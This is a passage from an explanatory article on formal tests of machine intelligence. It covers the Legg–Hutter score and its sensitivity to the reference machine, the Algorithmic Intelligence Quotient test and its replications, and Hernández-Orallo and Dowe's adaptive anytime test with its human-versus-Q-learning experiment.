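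Their strongest results use a **dogmatic prior**. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever after the first deviation. If the prior gives this environment enough weight, AIXI will follow the policy unless the rewards it expects from doing so are close to zero. While it follows the policy, it can't learn whether deviating would be punished, because its observations are the same either way.

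AIXI, the most intelligent agent by definition, can therefore score close to the minimum if its reference machine differs from the tester's. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost as high as any agent can on some reference machine. Hutter, who invented the Legg–Hutter score with Legg, concludes in a paper with Leike that it is "entirely subjective".

Without weights, an agent could be called optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every agent meets this criterion, because for any two agents that behave differently at some point, M contains an environment where the first agent's choice leads to heaven and the other's leads to hell.

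### Attempts to find a natural machine

The usual reply is that these machines are contrived and a sensible tester would never use them. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine. They proposed limiting the machine's complexity, for instance its number of internal states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly capable agents, and reported that the order of their simple example agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. Their expectation is plausible, but it applies to well-behaved machines and leaves open which machines those are.

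Markus Müller tried to answer this without relying on subjective judgment. He treated the machines as states of a random process, which moves from one machine to another with a probability that depends on the length of the program the first needs to emulate the second. The natural machines would be those where the process spent most of its time. Leike and Hutter describe the attempt as remarkable but unsuccessful, because the process never settles into a stable distribution.

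Another proposal accepts a machine only if it and some standard machine can emulate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that a limit on emulator length would be a poor defence against a machine that favours doing nothing. The machine that makes all agents equal needs m extra bits to emulate the standard machine, where m is the agent's lifetime in steps, so the limit would exclude it for an agent that lives 1,000 steps. The dogmatic machine needs far fewer, since 10 extra bits are enough to make AIXI obey the enforced policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. The standard machine can also emulate the dogmatic one with a fairly short program if the enforced policy is simple, as doing nothing is.

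Other researchers have stopped seeking a neutral reference machine and tried to build a better one. According to *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag and Hutter start from one reference machine and build better ones by making high-utility programs short. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, takes a weighted mixture over all universal machines and updates the weights on a dataset. Young proves that such a mixture is equivalent to an ordinary universal weighting, so averaging over machines does not remove the problem, and the tester now has to choose the machines' weights. But updating on the data gradually corrects a poor choice, and the average excess prediction error falls to zero as the dataset grows.

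Young's result concerns predicting sequences, where the predictor finds out when a guess is wrong, but an agent with a dogmatic prior never takes the action that would correct its error. The approach still has some appeal for a tester, since a collection of real tasks could determine which environments count as simple. The outcome would then depend on who collected the tasks and how.

### Objections to the weighting and to the sum

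The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. They note that simple and complex things coexist in nature, where particles form molecules and galaxies, and cells form mammals. They accept the use of simplicity in machine learning, where it helps with computation and with generalising from limited data, because those arguments don't assume that the truth is simple. They also find the word "simplicity" vague.

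K defines simplicity exactly once the reference machine is fixed, so the objection that simplicity is vague is really about the choice of machine. The other objection is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for expecting simplicity, so they give simple environments more weight. Agents that expect simplicity therefore succeed by construction, and their success cannot show that the expectation is reasonable. Someone who thinks agents mostly meet complicated environments has no reason to accept the score as a forecast of how an agent will perform in them.

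Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, question whether results from different environments can be added. They argue that Legg and Hutter's weighted sum assumes these results are commensurable, which realists about intelligence accept and pluralists deny. For example, desert ants find their way home by tracking distance and direction, which works on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Realists reply that ants and humans have different approximate solutions to the same problem, planning a path. Pluralists answer that this shared problem exists only in the analyst's description. Oldenburg and colleagues recognise that pluralism also has a drawback, because if every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes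 anything.

Υ can include a high value for the ant in deserts and a low one in forests, but the two values are comparable only if a unit of reward means the same in both. Legg and Hutter cap each environment's total reward at 1 but do not require that an agent can reach 1. No agent can earn more than a third of a point on the playground slide, so the slide counts for at most a third of what its weight suggests. These reward limits act as a second, hidden set of weights, which Occam's razor does not justify.

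### What researchers use the formula for

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the Legg–Hutter score to picture a continuum from human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) through artificial superintelligence (ASI) to AIXI at the theoretical limit. The paper describes this use as "not literal" and calculates no scores. Its working definitions are instead based on human performance. An AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. The positions of AGI and ASI on the scale are therefore based on a much narrower set of tasks than M.

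They also acknowledge that the score is incomputable, that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. One remedy they discuss is to restrict the class to tasks of current or future human interest. A milder one is to keep the whole class and change the reference machine so that interesting environments get more weight. Hernández-Orallo's complaint was that the choice of machine can produce almost any measure, and this remedy uses that freedom to let the tester decide what should count. But the tester then has to defend that choice, and can no longer claim that it follows from the theory of computation.

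Researchers who need to compute a score usually drop the infinite sum. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), which relates intelligence to energy use, describes Υ as practically uncomputable and replaces it with a finite list of tasks, each with a difficulty weight and a performance between 0 and 1. This is easy to compute, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights. Legg and Joel Veness stayed closer to the original formula and estimated it by running agents on randomly drawn programs.

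## Randomly drawn programs in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient test

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned Υ into a test that an ordinary computer can run, called the **Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient** (AIQ). The test generates random programs in a tiny programming language, runs each one as an environment for the agent, and averages the agent's rewards.

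### Drawing programs instead of weighting environments

Legg and Veness avoid having to compute the weights 2^(−K(μ)) by drawing programs. A computer produces random bits until they form a complete program, so a particular program of l bits turns up with probability 2^(−l). This is also the weight that a program of that length should have. The correction factor p/q is therefore 1 for every program, and the score is a plain mean:

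AIQ(π) = (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, s), summed over the N programs s drawn.

V̂(π, s) is the reward that agent π collects in a single run of program s. The tester does not need to check whether a shorter program would produce the same environment.

The mean doesn't quite estimate Υ, because the AIQ test counts every program for an environment towards its weight, while Υ counts only the shortest. Suppose environment X has a single program, of 10 bits, and Y has four programs of 11 bits each. Υ gives X twice the weight of Y, but the AIQ test is twice as likely to draw one of Y's programs as X's. In theory the two weightings agree up to a constant factor, but a factor of four is enough to reverse the order here.

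### Environments in a language of ten symbols

The reference machine runs BF, a language by Urban Müller with eight instructions. The instructions move a pointer left or right along a tape of cells, increase or decrease the current cell by one, read a symbol, write a symbol, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness chose BF because random programs are easy to generate in it. They added an instruction that puts a random symbol in the current cell, so that environments can involve chance. Another symbol marks the end of the program.

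The end marker gives long programs considerable combined weight, as in the encodings compared for Υ. In a sample of 200,000 acceptable programs, almost 40 per cent had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness looked at some of the programs and found those under five symbols uninteresting, while many of those with around 30 seemed incomprehensible.

In each cycle, the machine places the agent's latest and earlier actions on an input tape and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward and the second becomes the observation. In the standard setting, each tape cell holds one of five symbols, which correspond to rewards of −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100.

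The program `,..` reads an action and writes it twice. If the first input cell holds the latest action, an agent that discovers the highest-numbered action earns 100 in every cycle. The program `%.,.` writes a random symbol as the reward and then returns the agent's action as the observation, so the agent cannot influence its reward.

An extra random bit at the start of each program determines whether the machine reverses the sign of every reward. Legg and Veness added it so that an agent acting at random would score zero, a baseline that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had suggested. Any agent that ignores its rewards also has an expected score of zero, because it acts the same way in both versions of a program and its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. An agent that always chooses the highest-numbered action earns 100 per cycle in `,..` and −100 in the reversed version, while one that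 learns from rewards can earn nearly 100 in both.

Because of this symmetry, an agent that does nothing scores zero on any machine when the sign bit is used, so Leike and Hutter's result that such an agent can score almost as high as any other does not apply. The choice of machine can still change the ranking of agents that learn.

### Departures from the definition

| Υ | AIQ test | Effect on the quantity estimated |
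|---|---|---|
| Each environment counts once, at its shortest length | Every program drawn counts | Changes the weights |
| The interaction never ends | Each run has a fixed number of cycles | Changes it, and each run length defines a different quantity |
| The total reward is at most 1 | The reward in each cycle is between −100 and 100 | Changes how much each environment and each cycle can contribute |
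| An environment may compute for as long as it likes | At most 1,000 steps per cycle | Removes slow environments |
| All computable environments with bounded total reward | The program must contain both a read and a write instruction | Removes some environments that ignore the agent |
| Exact expected results over infinitely many environments | One run of each program in a finite sample | None, but adds sampling error |

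Legg and Veness had to change the rewards because nobody can tell in general whether a program's rewards will add up to more than 1. They first considered discounting, which would let the tester stop a run once the remaining rewards could no longer matter. But discounting gives the least weight to late cycles, when the agent has had the most time to learn, so they weight all cycles equally and stop after a fixed number. They report scores on the scale of a single reward, from −100 to 100.

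The step limit discards two kinds of program that no tester can fully separate. Some get stuck in a cycle and never respond, so they don't describe an environment, and discarding them does no harm. Others would eventually respond and belong to the class that Υ covers. About 90 per cent of programs stay within the limit. Legg and Veness also ran the test with a higher limit and saw no measurable effect, which suggests that the slow environments made little difference to the agents they tested.

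They also delete pointless code from each program, such as an instruction to add one followed by an instruction to subtract one. This makes the environment run faster without changing its behavior or the aggregate score, except when the deletion removes a pointless endless loop.

Given these choices, the test estimates an agent's average reward over a fixed number of cycles in BF programs that pass the filters, with each program weighted by its probability of being drawn. Drawing more programs brings the score closer to this average but not to Υ.

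### Getting more information from each run

A learning agent may need 100,000 cycles in a single environment, so testing it on a large sample of programs takes a long time. Legg and Veness first split the work between processor cores, which can easily make the test ten times faster, and then used three statistical methods to reduce the error.

The most effective method was adaptive stratified sampling. The test sorts programs into strata by length and by whether they contain certain symbol patterns. It estimates how much an agent's results vary within each stratum, then draws more programs from strata with large variation and total weight. Suppose two strata have equal weight and standard deviations of 40 and 10. Splitting 100 draws equally gives a standard error of about 2.9, while drawing 80 from the first and 20 from the second reduces it to 2.5. Adaptive stratified sampling improved performance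 about fourfold.

The sampling distribution q now differs from the task weights p, but the score still uses the strata's original weights, so it estimates the same aggregate. When Legg and Veness tested one of their learning agents, the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer fell from almost 40 per cent to 20 per cent. The sampler instead drew more programs of 20 to 40 symbols, although its design did not assume that longer programs were more informative.

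Comparing two agents on the same programs also helps, because neither can benefit from an easier sample. If each score has a standard error of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 0.45, compared with 1.41 for separate samples. The smaller error matters most to a developer checking whether a small change has improved an agent.

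The third method uses the sign bit to run every program twice, once with normal rewards and once with reversed rewards. An agent that does well by luck in one version tends to do badly in the other, so the errors partly cancel. The benefit was very large for the random agent but typically less than a factor of 1.5 for the others.

### The first scores

Legg and Veness tested six agents. The simplest, Random, chooses actions at random, ignoring observations and rewards. Freq tracks the average reward for each action and usually chooses the action with the highest average, but ignores observations. Three agents use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action after each observation and updates the estimates from the rewards received. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also updates the estimates for earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a runnable approximation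 of AIXI that learns a model of the environment from recent history and plans by simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness tested each agent on 10,000 samples, except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many. With runs of 100,000 cycles, Random scored zero, and the others ranked as expected, from lowest to highest: Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. Scores were lower in shorter runs because the agents had less time to learn. The order stayed the same, except that MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned slowly. Attempts to adjust it for shorter runs failed. An agent's rank therefore depends on the run length, which Υ does not specify because its interactions never end.

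The test could also detect differences between versions of one agent. In runs of 50,000 cycles, MC-AIXI's score rose consistently as it simulated more futures. A longer history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

The test ranked the agents in the expected order, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that it measures intelligence. These agents differ in obvious ways, and many tests of reinforcement learning would probably rank them similarly. Legg and Veness claim only that the theory behaves as expected when suitably approximated.

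To find out how much the reference machine mattered, Legg and Veness tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, added observation cells, and swapped the order of reward and observation. The agents learned more slowly with more symbols or larger observations, but the results were otherwise similar. All of these machines are variants of BF, so the experiment shows little about machines with a different design. Legg and Veness suggest that a machine resembling the Lisp language would favour agents that are good at handling lists. They acknowledge that BF is a single data point, but take some encouragement from its being the first machine they tried. They suggest the C-test's machine, with added instructions for reading and writing, as a second reference machine.

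### Replications and later agents

In *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, Vadinský (2016) repeated the experiments with newly drawn programs. The scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents were within 1.4 points of the originals at every run length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before in runs of 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower in runs of 100,000, with margins of error below 2 points. Legg and Veness had not published MC-AIXI's exact settings. In the standard setting, the order of the agents' best scores stayed the same.

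Changing the number of observation cells again made little difference. But with more symbols, and so more possible actions, all agents except Freq scored lower, and their ranking changed. MC-AIXI's score fell the most. The lower scores fit the slower learning that Legg and Veness had already reported, but the new ranking contradicts their finding that the results stayed much the same. Vadinský used the same five configurations of each agent on every machine, and suggests that these may have been too finely tuned to five symbols.

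Tuning had a large effect on MC-AIXI's score. Vadinský ran the agent with 840 different configurations, and in runs of 100,000 cycles the average score was 47.5. Configurations that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned further averaged 49.5. The worst group of 16 configurations averaged 26.8, and the best group of 192 averaged 51.9. The best group used a history depth of eight, the depth at which Legg and Veness had seen the benefit of a longer history level off. The 25-point gap between the worst and best groups is much larger than the discrepancies between the two sets of experiments, so a published AIQ partly reflects how long someone searched for good settings.

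Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, concludes that the test seems reliable, but depends on the reference machine and its settings, and may be too simple to reveal large differences between agents. A Czech thesis on the presumptions of intelligent behaviour, *Analýza předpokladů inteligentního chování počítačových systémů*, found that 17 per cent of the sampled programs return random rewards, like `%.,.` above. These programs cannot distinguish between agents, and because their average reward is zero, even a perfect agent can score no more than 83.

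Other programs pass the filters for a different reason. One of Vadinský's examples, `[+.>]-,,#`, contains both a read and a write instruction, but the write instruction is inside a loop that runs only if the current cell is not zero. If the tape is blank at the start of a cycle, the machine skips the loop and the program writes nothing. Vadinský proposed finding such classes of programs by searching for patterns in their code.

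Later researchers, many of them Vadinský's students in Prague, used the test on other learning algorithms. Kurek, in *Vyhodnocení agenta SARSA v testu algoritmického IQ*, found that SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, scored lower than Q-learning, as expected, and took this as support for the test's validity. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two methods from deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the actions. Given enough training, their best scores were comparable to Q-learning's, but scores differed greatly in short runs.

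In *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ*, Dvořák found no significant difference between plain Q-learning and deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network, even after using an evolutionary search to find good settings. A neural network can handle a very large number of situations, but an environment with five symbols and one observation cell offers little opportunity to use this advantage. The result supports Vadinský's suspicion that the standard setting is too simple.

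Researchers were still using the test in 2025. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) presented the work on deep Q-learning at a conference on artificial general intelligence, in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*. Dlouhý (2025) returned to the question of settings in *Explorative analysis of the effects of hyperparameters on Q-learning*. Marek added an agent that combines Q-learning with planning in *Implementace agenta Dyna-Q do testu algoritmického IQ*. The agent did better with less planning, unlike MC-AIXI, which had benefited from more. Marek warns that the evaluation was too limited to be conclusive.

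### Cheap sampling or careful preparation

Legg and Veness consider efficiency a major advantage of their test over the C-test. Finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test took more than 2 trillion program runs, because the tester had to check whether a shorter program would do the same. If the number of runs keeps growing at the same rate, a 30-symbol program would need about 4 × 10^24, and AIQ's adaptive sampler concentrates on programs of about this length. AIQ skips this check, so a program can run as soon as the computer has drawn it. Legg and Veness acknowledge the drawback that the tester knows only the length of one program for each environment, not the environment's complexity.

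Hernández-Orallo replied in the 2014 note on the C-test that they were calculating the wrong thing. The difficulty of an interactive task depends on its solution, and a long program may have a short solution. More importantly, a test should be practical when someone takes it. Psychologists spend most of their effort preparing good items, and discard those that do not discriminate between test-takers or whose difficulty is doubtful. Hernández-Orallo would rather use a lot of computing time to prepare a few good tasks in advance than give every agent thousands of useless ones.

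Whether testing time or the work of preparing items matters more depends on who is taking the test. An AIQ test with 10,000 runs of 100,000 cycles requires a billion actions. A fast program can manage that, but a person choosing one action per second would need about 32 years. Even with runs of 1,000 cycles, the person would need nearly four months without a break. The AIQ test therefore covers a universal range of environments but is not practical for every kind of subject. The work of preparing items, by contrast, is the same however many subjects take the test, and one systematic search through short programs can grade many items at once.

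Fresh random programs have the advantage that a developer cannot prepare for them individually. A small set of carefully prepared items loses its value once it leaks, unless the tester can keep producing more.

The two approaches can be combined. In *Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ*, Štipl graded the difficulty of AIQ environments and found that those easier than the median determine 70 per cent of the score. Štipl's d-AIQ score gives each of 13 difficulty levels the same weight, about 7.7 per cent, much as the C-test does with an exponent of zero. The d-AIQ scores differed significantly from the original scores, but they discriminated significantly better between agents on only one variant of the BF machine. Hernández-Orallo's proposal is to choose better tasks before the agent begins. d-AIQ only partly tests this proposal, because reweighting the results cannot make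 an uninformative program informative.

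## The anytime intelligence test and its adaptive choice of environments

In 2010, a year before the AIQ test appeared, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an **anytime test**, which adapts to its subject. They wanted it to work for people, animals and machines of any speed and ability, even if the tester knew nothing about the subject beforehand. The test needs to adapt because a person would take decades to finish a full AIQ test, while a tester would learn little about a capable program from a test easy enough for a small child. The tester can stop at any moment and get a score, which should become more reliable the longer the test has run.

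"Measuring Universal Intelligence: Towards an Anytime Intelligence Test" compares the test to a random collection of video games in which players spend a short time on easy games and longer on harder ones. It describes the Turing test as the first anytime test in artificial intelligence, because a human judge learns more from a longer conversation and can choose each question in response to the last answer. But the Turing test needs a human judge and measures resemblance to humans. In the anytime test, a short algorithm chooses the next environment.

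### Restrictions on the environments

Many computable environments would waste the subject's time, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe restrict the class in three ways. The first restriction concerns slow environments. Levin's Kt adds running time to program length, but an environment never finishes running, so its total time has no limit. They count the slowest single response instead:

Ktmax(μ, n) = min [ l(p) + log t(p, n) ], taken over all programs p that produce μ.

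Here l(p) is the length of the program in bits, and t(p, n) is the longest time, in computing steps, that it takes to respond during the first n interactions, whatever the agent does. The weight of an environment is 2^(−Ktmax). Among environments with programs of equal length, one whose slowest response takes a billion steps is about a million times less likely to be chosen than one whose slowest response takes a thousand. The limit n makes Ktmax computable. It also allows the class to include environments that slow down gradually, such as one that checks at each step i whether i is prime.

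Other environments reach a point where nothing the agent does matters, like the heavens and hells in Leike and Hutter's examples. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe admit only **reward-sensitive** environments. After any sequence of actions a, there must be two continuations b and c, equally long and at most n actions each, that lead to different total rewards:

R(a, b) ≠ R(a, c).

The condition allows mistakes with permanent consequences, such as going through the wrong door and never being able to return, as long as the agent's later actions can still affect its rewards. Requiring every mistake to be reversible would have been simpler, but many real situations offer no second chance. Draughts can fail the condition because a player may reach a position where every move loses. It would pass if losing in 45 moves scored better than losing in 25. The condition sets no minimum difference in reward,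 so unless the tester adds a threshold, an environment that traps the agent in very low rewards can pass because one action earns a millionth of a point more than another.

The third restriction concerns the scale of the rewards. Legg and Hutter let an environment pay out at most 1 in total, so an agent's average reward per action sinks towards zero the longer it plays. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead let each reward lie between −1 and 1, and require **balanced** environments, in which an agent acting at random has an expected total of zero:

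E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] = 0 for a random agent.

In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball lie in two of three cells, and the agent presses one of three buttons, one for each cell. Pressing the white ball's button earns 1, the black ball's earns −1, and the empty cell's earns 0. Of the four equally likely arrangements, two put the white ball in the first cell and none puts the black ball there. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages 1/2. One that always presses the second averages −1/4, as does one that always presses the third, and a random robot averages 0. Every environment in the anytime test has to be balanced by itself, whereas the AIQ test uses a sign bit to balance each program against its reversed version.

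Negative rewards need not be punishments. An ape might get nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward from −1/3 to 1/3, and two pieces for anything higher.

### Giving credit for speed

The main version of the test gives the agent a fixed time τ in each environment, so that speed counts. Adding up rewards would favour agents that are fast but barely better than random. Averaging them invites another trick: an agent can act at random until its average happens to be positive, then do nothing for the rest of the time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore average only the first n* rewards, where

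n* = n · t/τ, rounded down,

n is the number of actions the agent has completed, and t is the time of its last action. Suppose an agent makes 20 moves in the first 15 seconds of a minute and then stops. Only the first five rewards count, so the lucky run that persuaded it to stop is lost.

### Choosing the next environment

A test with a fixed number of environments and a fixed time for each would suit some subjects better than others. In a complex environment, a strong agent may look no better than a random one if it has too little time to learn. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered correcting each result for complexity and time, but they expected endless argument over the correction and preferred to adjust complexity and time during the test.

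The algorithm starts with a complexity level ξ of 1 and a time τ of one microsecond, then repeats three steps:

1. Choose an unused environment with a complexity between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, raise ξ by 1 and look again.
2. Let the agent interact with it for time τ, and record the average reward r.
3. Multiply ξ by 1 + r/2, and multiply τ by 1.5.

When the test ends, the score is the mean of all the recorded values of r. A tester who knows something about the subject can begin elsewhere. Suppose the test starts at level 8 with ten seconds per environment, and the agent gets these invented results:

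| Round | Level ξ | Time allowed | Average reward r | Next level | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 s | 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 s | 0.4 | 12 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 12 | 22.5 s | −0.5 | 9 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 9 | 33.75 s | 0.2 | 9.9 | 0.15 |

The failure in round 3 lowers the complexity, but the time allowed keeps growing. The test increases the time regardless of rewards, to find the pace at which an unknown subject can act.

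This search lowers the scores of slow subjects. Someone who needs a second to act can do nothing in the first 35 rounds of a test that starts at one microsecond. Those rounds take less than three seconds altogether, but each counts as a zero in the average. A 20-minute test completes 49 rounds, so even perfect results in the other 14 would give a score of only 0.29. After a year the highest possible score would still be about 0.53, because each round lasts 50% longer than the one before. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to affect the score and expect its influence to fall as the test gets longer, but it falls very slowly. They also define a version that limits the number of actions instead of the time. A subject that does badly on the timed version and well on the untimed one is probably slow but intelligent.

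The test changes the level in proportion to the reward to prevent cheating. Otherwise, an agent could do very well in an easy environment, fail the next one by a tiny margin to return to the easy level, and repeat this indefinitely. This works only partly, because an agent can still alternate between a reward of 1, which multiplies the level by 3/2, and a reward of −2/3, which brings it back. Such an agent averages 1/6 without leaving the easy levels, at least until they run out of unused environments.

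### What the adaptive score estimates

In the C-test, every subject faces the same mix of difficulties. The AIQ test may sample differently for each agent, but it reweights the results. In the anytime test, the sampling distribution q depends on the subject's results, and the algorithm averages those results without correcting for this dependence. The score therefore does not estimate a weighted sum Ψ with the same weights for every subject.

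Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, describe the result as a measure of how far an agent can get in complexity and speed. Yet the algorithm reports average reward, and in 2010 they had said that they did not intend ξ to be a further component of intelligence. The two descriptions are closer than they look. Because each reward multiplies the level by 1 + r/2, small rewards give approximately

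score ≈ (2/N) · ln(final level / first level),

where N is the number of rounds, provided that the level never rises merely because environments have run out. In the example above, where the rewards are large, the formula gives 0.11 instead of 0.15.

After the same number of rounds, the score roughly ranks agents by the level they have reached, but it shrinks once the level stops rising. If two agents start at level 1 and settle at levels 10 and 40, they score about 0.15 and 0.25 after 30 rounds, and about half as much after 60. A longer test would locate an agent's level more precisely, but the agent's score would move towards zero. Adaptive tests for people avoid this by using a statistical model to estimate ability from answers to different questions.

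Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect a capable agent's level not to settle. They argue that complex environments contain simple ones. For example, an environment may behave like μ₁ if the agent's first action is "left" and like μ₂ otherwise. Its complexity is roughly that of μ₁ and μ₂ together, but the agent faces only one of them. If most very complex environments are like this, a capable agent will keep earning positive rewards, and its average reward may converge to a positive limit. That limit would be the aggregate, the agent's expected reward as complexity goes to infinity.

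Hernández-Orallo and Dowe list convergence among the results still to be shown. They also suggest that an agent moving at random in a huge environment reaches a simple sub-environment about as often as a universal distribution would draw it. If so, the limit would again depend mostly on simple patterns, which is a problem because one purpose of the adaptive test was to avoid their influence.

For the same reason, raising ξ does not guarantee a harder task. The difficult part of an environment may be reachable only through one sequence of ten left-or-right choices, which a random explorer finds on average once in 1,024 attempts. Simple rules can also produce a hard task. Go has simpler rules than chess but is not easy to play well.

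### One task, many interfaces

A universal test also needs an interface that each subject can use. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of Kate Allatt, a patient with locked-in syndrome whom others believed to be in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. She would have scored zero on any test that required speech or handwriting. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a universal test as one task with an unlimited number of possible interfaces, one for each kind of subject.

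A fair interface must not add information about the task or hide any. One way to ensure this is a one-to-one correspondence between the task's symbols and what the subject perceives or does. However, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that translating between the two may itself take computation. Equal information therefore does not ensure equal difficulty, which a fair comparison requires. For example, an encrypted map of a maze contains the same information as the plain map, but the subject must break the code before solving the maze.

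Interfaces influenced the choice of environments in anYnt, a research project that ran from 2009 to 2011. Its website, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, describes the ultimate goal as a universal and practical way to measure the intelligence of higher animals, humans and machines. According to *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012), the project rejected a flat grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction that helps them on a grid, and because a programmer can easily build distances and two-dimensional movement into a program. The project instead used cells with arbitrary connections, where "left" and "near" have no fixed meaning.

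Two special agents, Good and Evil, move between the cells. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones, and the subject collects the rewards in its cell. Good and Evil follow the same program, which makes the environment balanced. In the full version, this shared program can be any program a computer can run, and the cells may contain other objects and agents.

### People against Q-learning

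Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified test to 20 people and to Q-learning, one of the simple learning algorithms from the AIQ experiments. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50. In a related thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) wrote that for the test to succeed, the measured difference between people and the algorithm should match the real difference one would expect.

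Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells. The subject made 350 moves in total, from 20 in the smallest environment to 80 in the largest, which the experimenters expected to take a person about 20 minutes. Good and Evil each repeated a fixed sequence of random actions, whose average length equalled the number of cells. There was no time limit, and the choice of environments did not adapt to the subject. Both kinds of subject could see every cell, but had to find out which of the two agents was Good.

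People saw coloured squares on a screen and moved by clicking. The designers chose neutral symbols for Good and Evil, since a skull and crossbones would have revealed which one was Evil. An upward arrow in a green circle marked a positive reward and a downward arrow in a red circle a negative one, so that people did not have to work out what a reward looked like. Q-learning received the contents of the cells as data. The experimenters had already tried 400 combinations of its settings on random environments.

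| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between reward and complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |
| Environment sizes at which that correlation was significant | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

People and Q-learning both did clearly better than a random agent's expected score of zero, but the difference between them was not significant. The published test statistic implies a 95 per cent interval for the difference from about 0.05 in favour of people to about 0.09 in favour of Q-learning. Although the experiment was small, this interval makes a large human advantage on these tasks unlikely.

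The correlations are more encouraging. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated an environment's complexity by compressing the sequence of actions that Good and Evil followed, and both kinds of subject earned less when the sequence was harder to compress. Hernández-Orallo later described the results as consistent for each kind of subject separately but less reasonable when put together. The IQ tests that Sanghi and Dowe's program passed also gave less reasonable results when different kinds of subject were compared.

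### Explaining the missing gap

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo list possible reasons: the test was a prototype, it did not adapt, its patterns were simple, and it included no noise or social behaviour. They conclude that the prototype may still be universal, because it works for different kinds of subject, but does not measure intelligence properly.

Adaptation could reveal a human advantage only if people did better than Q-learning at some level of complexity. The correlations are weak evidence of this, since Q-learning's rewards fell more consistently as complexity rose. But differences between the 20 people also weaken the correlation between their rewards and complexity, and people found some patterns in the most complex exercises very difficult. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted that longer tests would help people, because Q-learning needs many interactions to learn and might increase its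 lead. The complete anytime test would not have helped people either, because it rewards speed, and a program can make a great many moves in the four seconds that the experimenters allowed a person for each move.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the environments were small enough for Q-learning to store a value for every situation. This is plausible with three cells, where the subject, Good and Evil can be arranged in only 18 ways. With nine cells there are 648 arrangements, though the fixed sequences make some of them unreachable, and the subject has only 80 moves. If a small table of values were the main reason for Q-learning's performance, it should have done worse in the larger environments, but the number of cells had no significant effect on either subject's score.

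The other explanations concern the tasks. People could not build on what they had learned in earlier exercises, nothing in the environment reacted to them, and there was no noise. If these explanations are correct, the task class or its weights were wrong. An adaptive procedure cannot supply tasks that the class lacks, just as new letter series could not fix the C-test.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues came close to this conclusion. They suspected that the problem lay in the distribution of environments, arguing that a universal distribution makes rich interaction practically impossible even when complexity is high. That may well be true of the full class, but their experiment did not sample from a universal distribution. They generated the sequences for Good and Evil by choosing actions at random. They had also described a distribution in which half of all environments would have only two cells,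 but they used one environment of each size from three to nine cells. The result is therefore evidence against the simplified class, but little evidence about what a universal distribution would have produced.

The score may also accurately measure the narrower ability to learn the rules of a small, arbitrary world from scratch. The test used neutral symbols and arbitrary connections to make the comparison fair, but these gave people little chance to use what they already knew. A test that let people use their knowledge might show the expected gap, but it would partly measure that knowledge.

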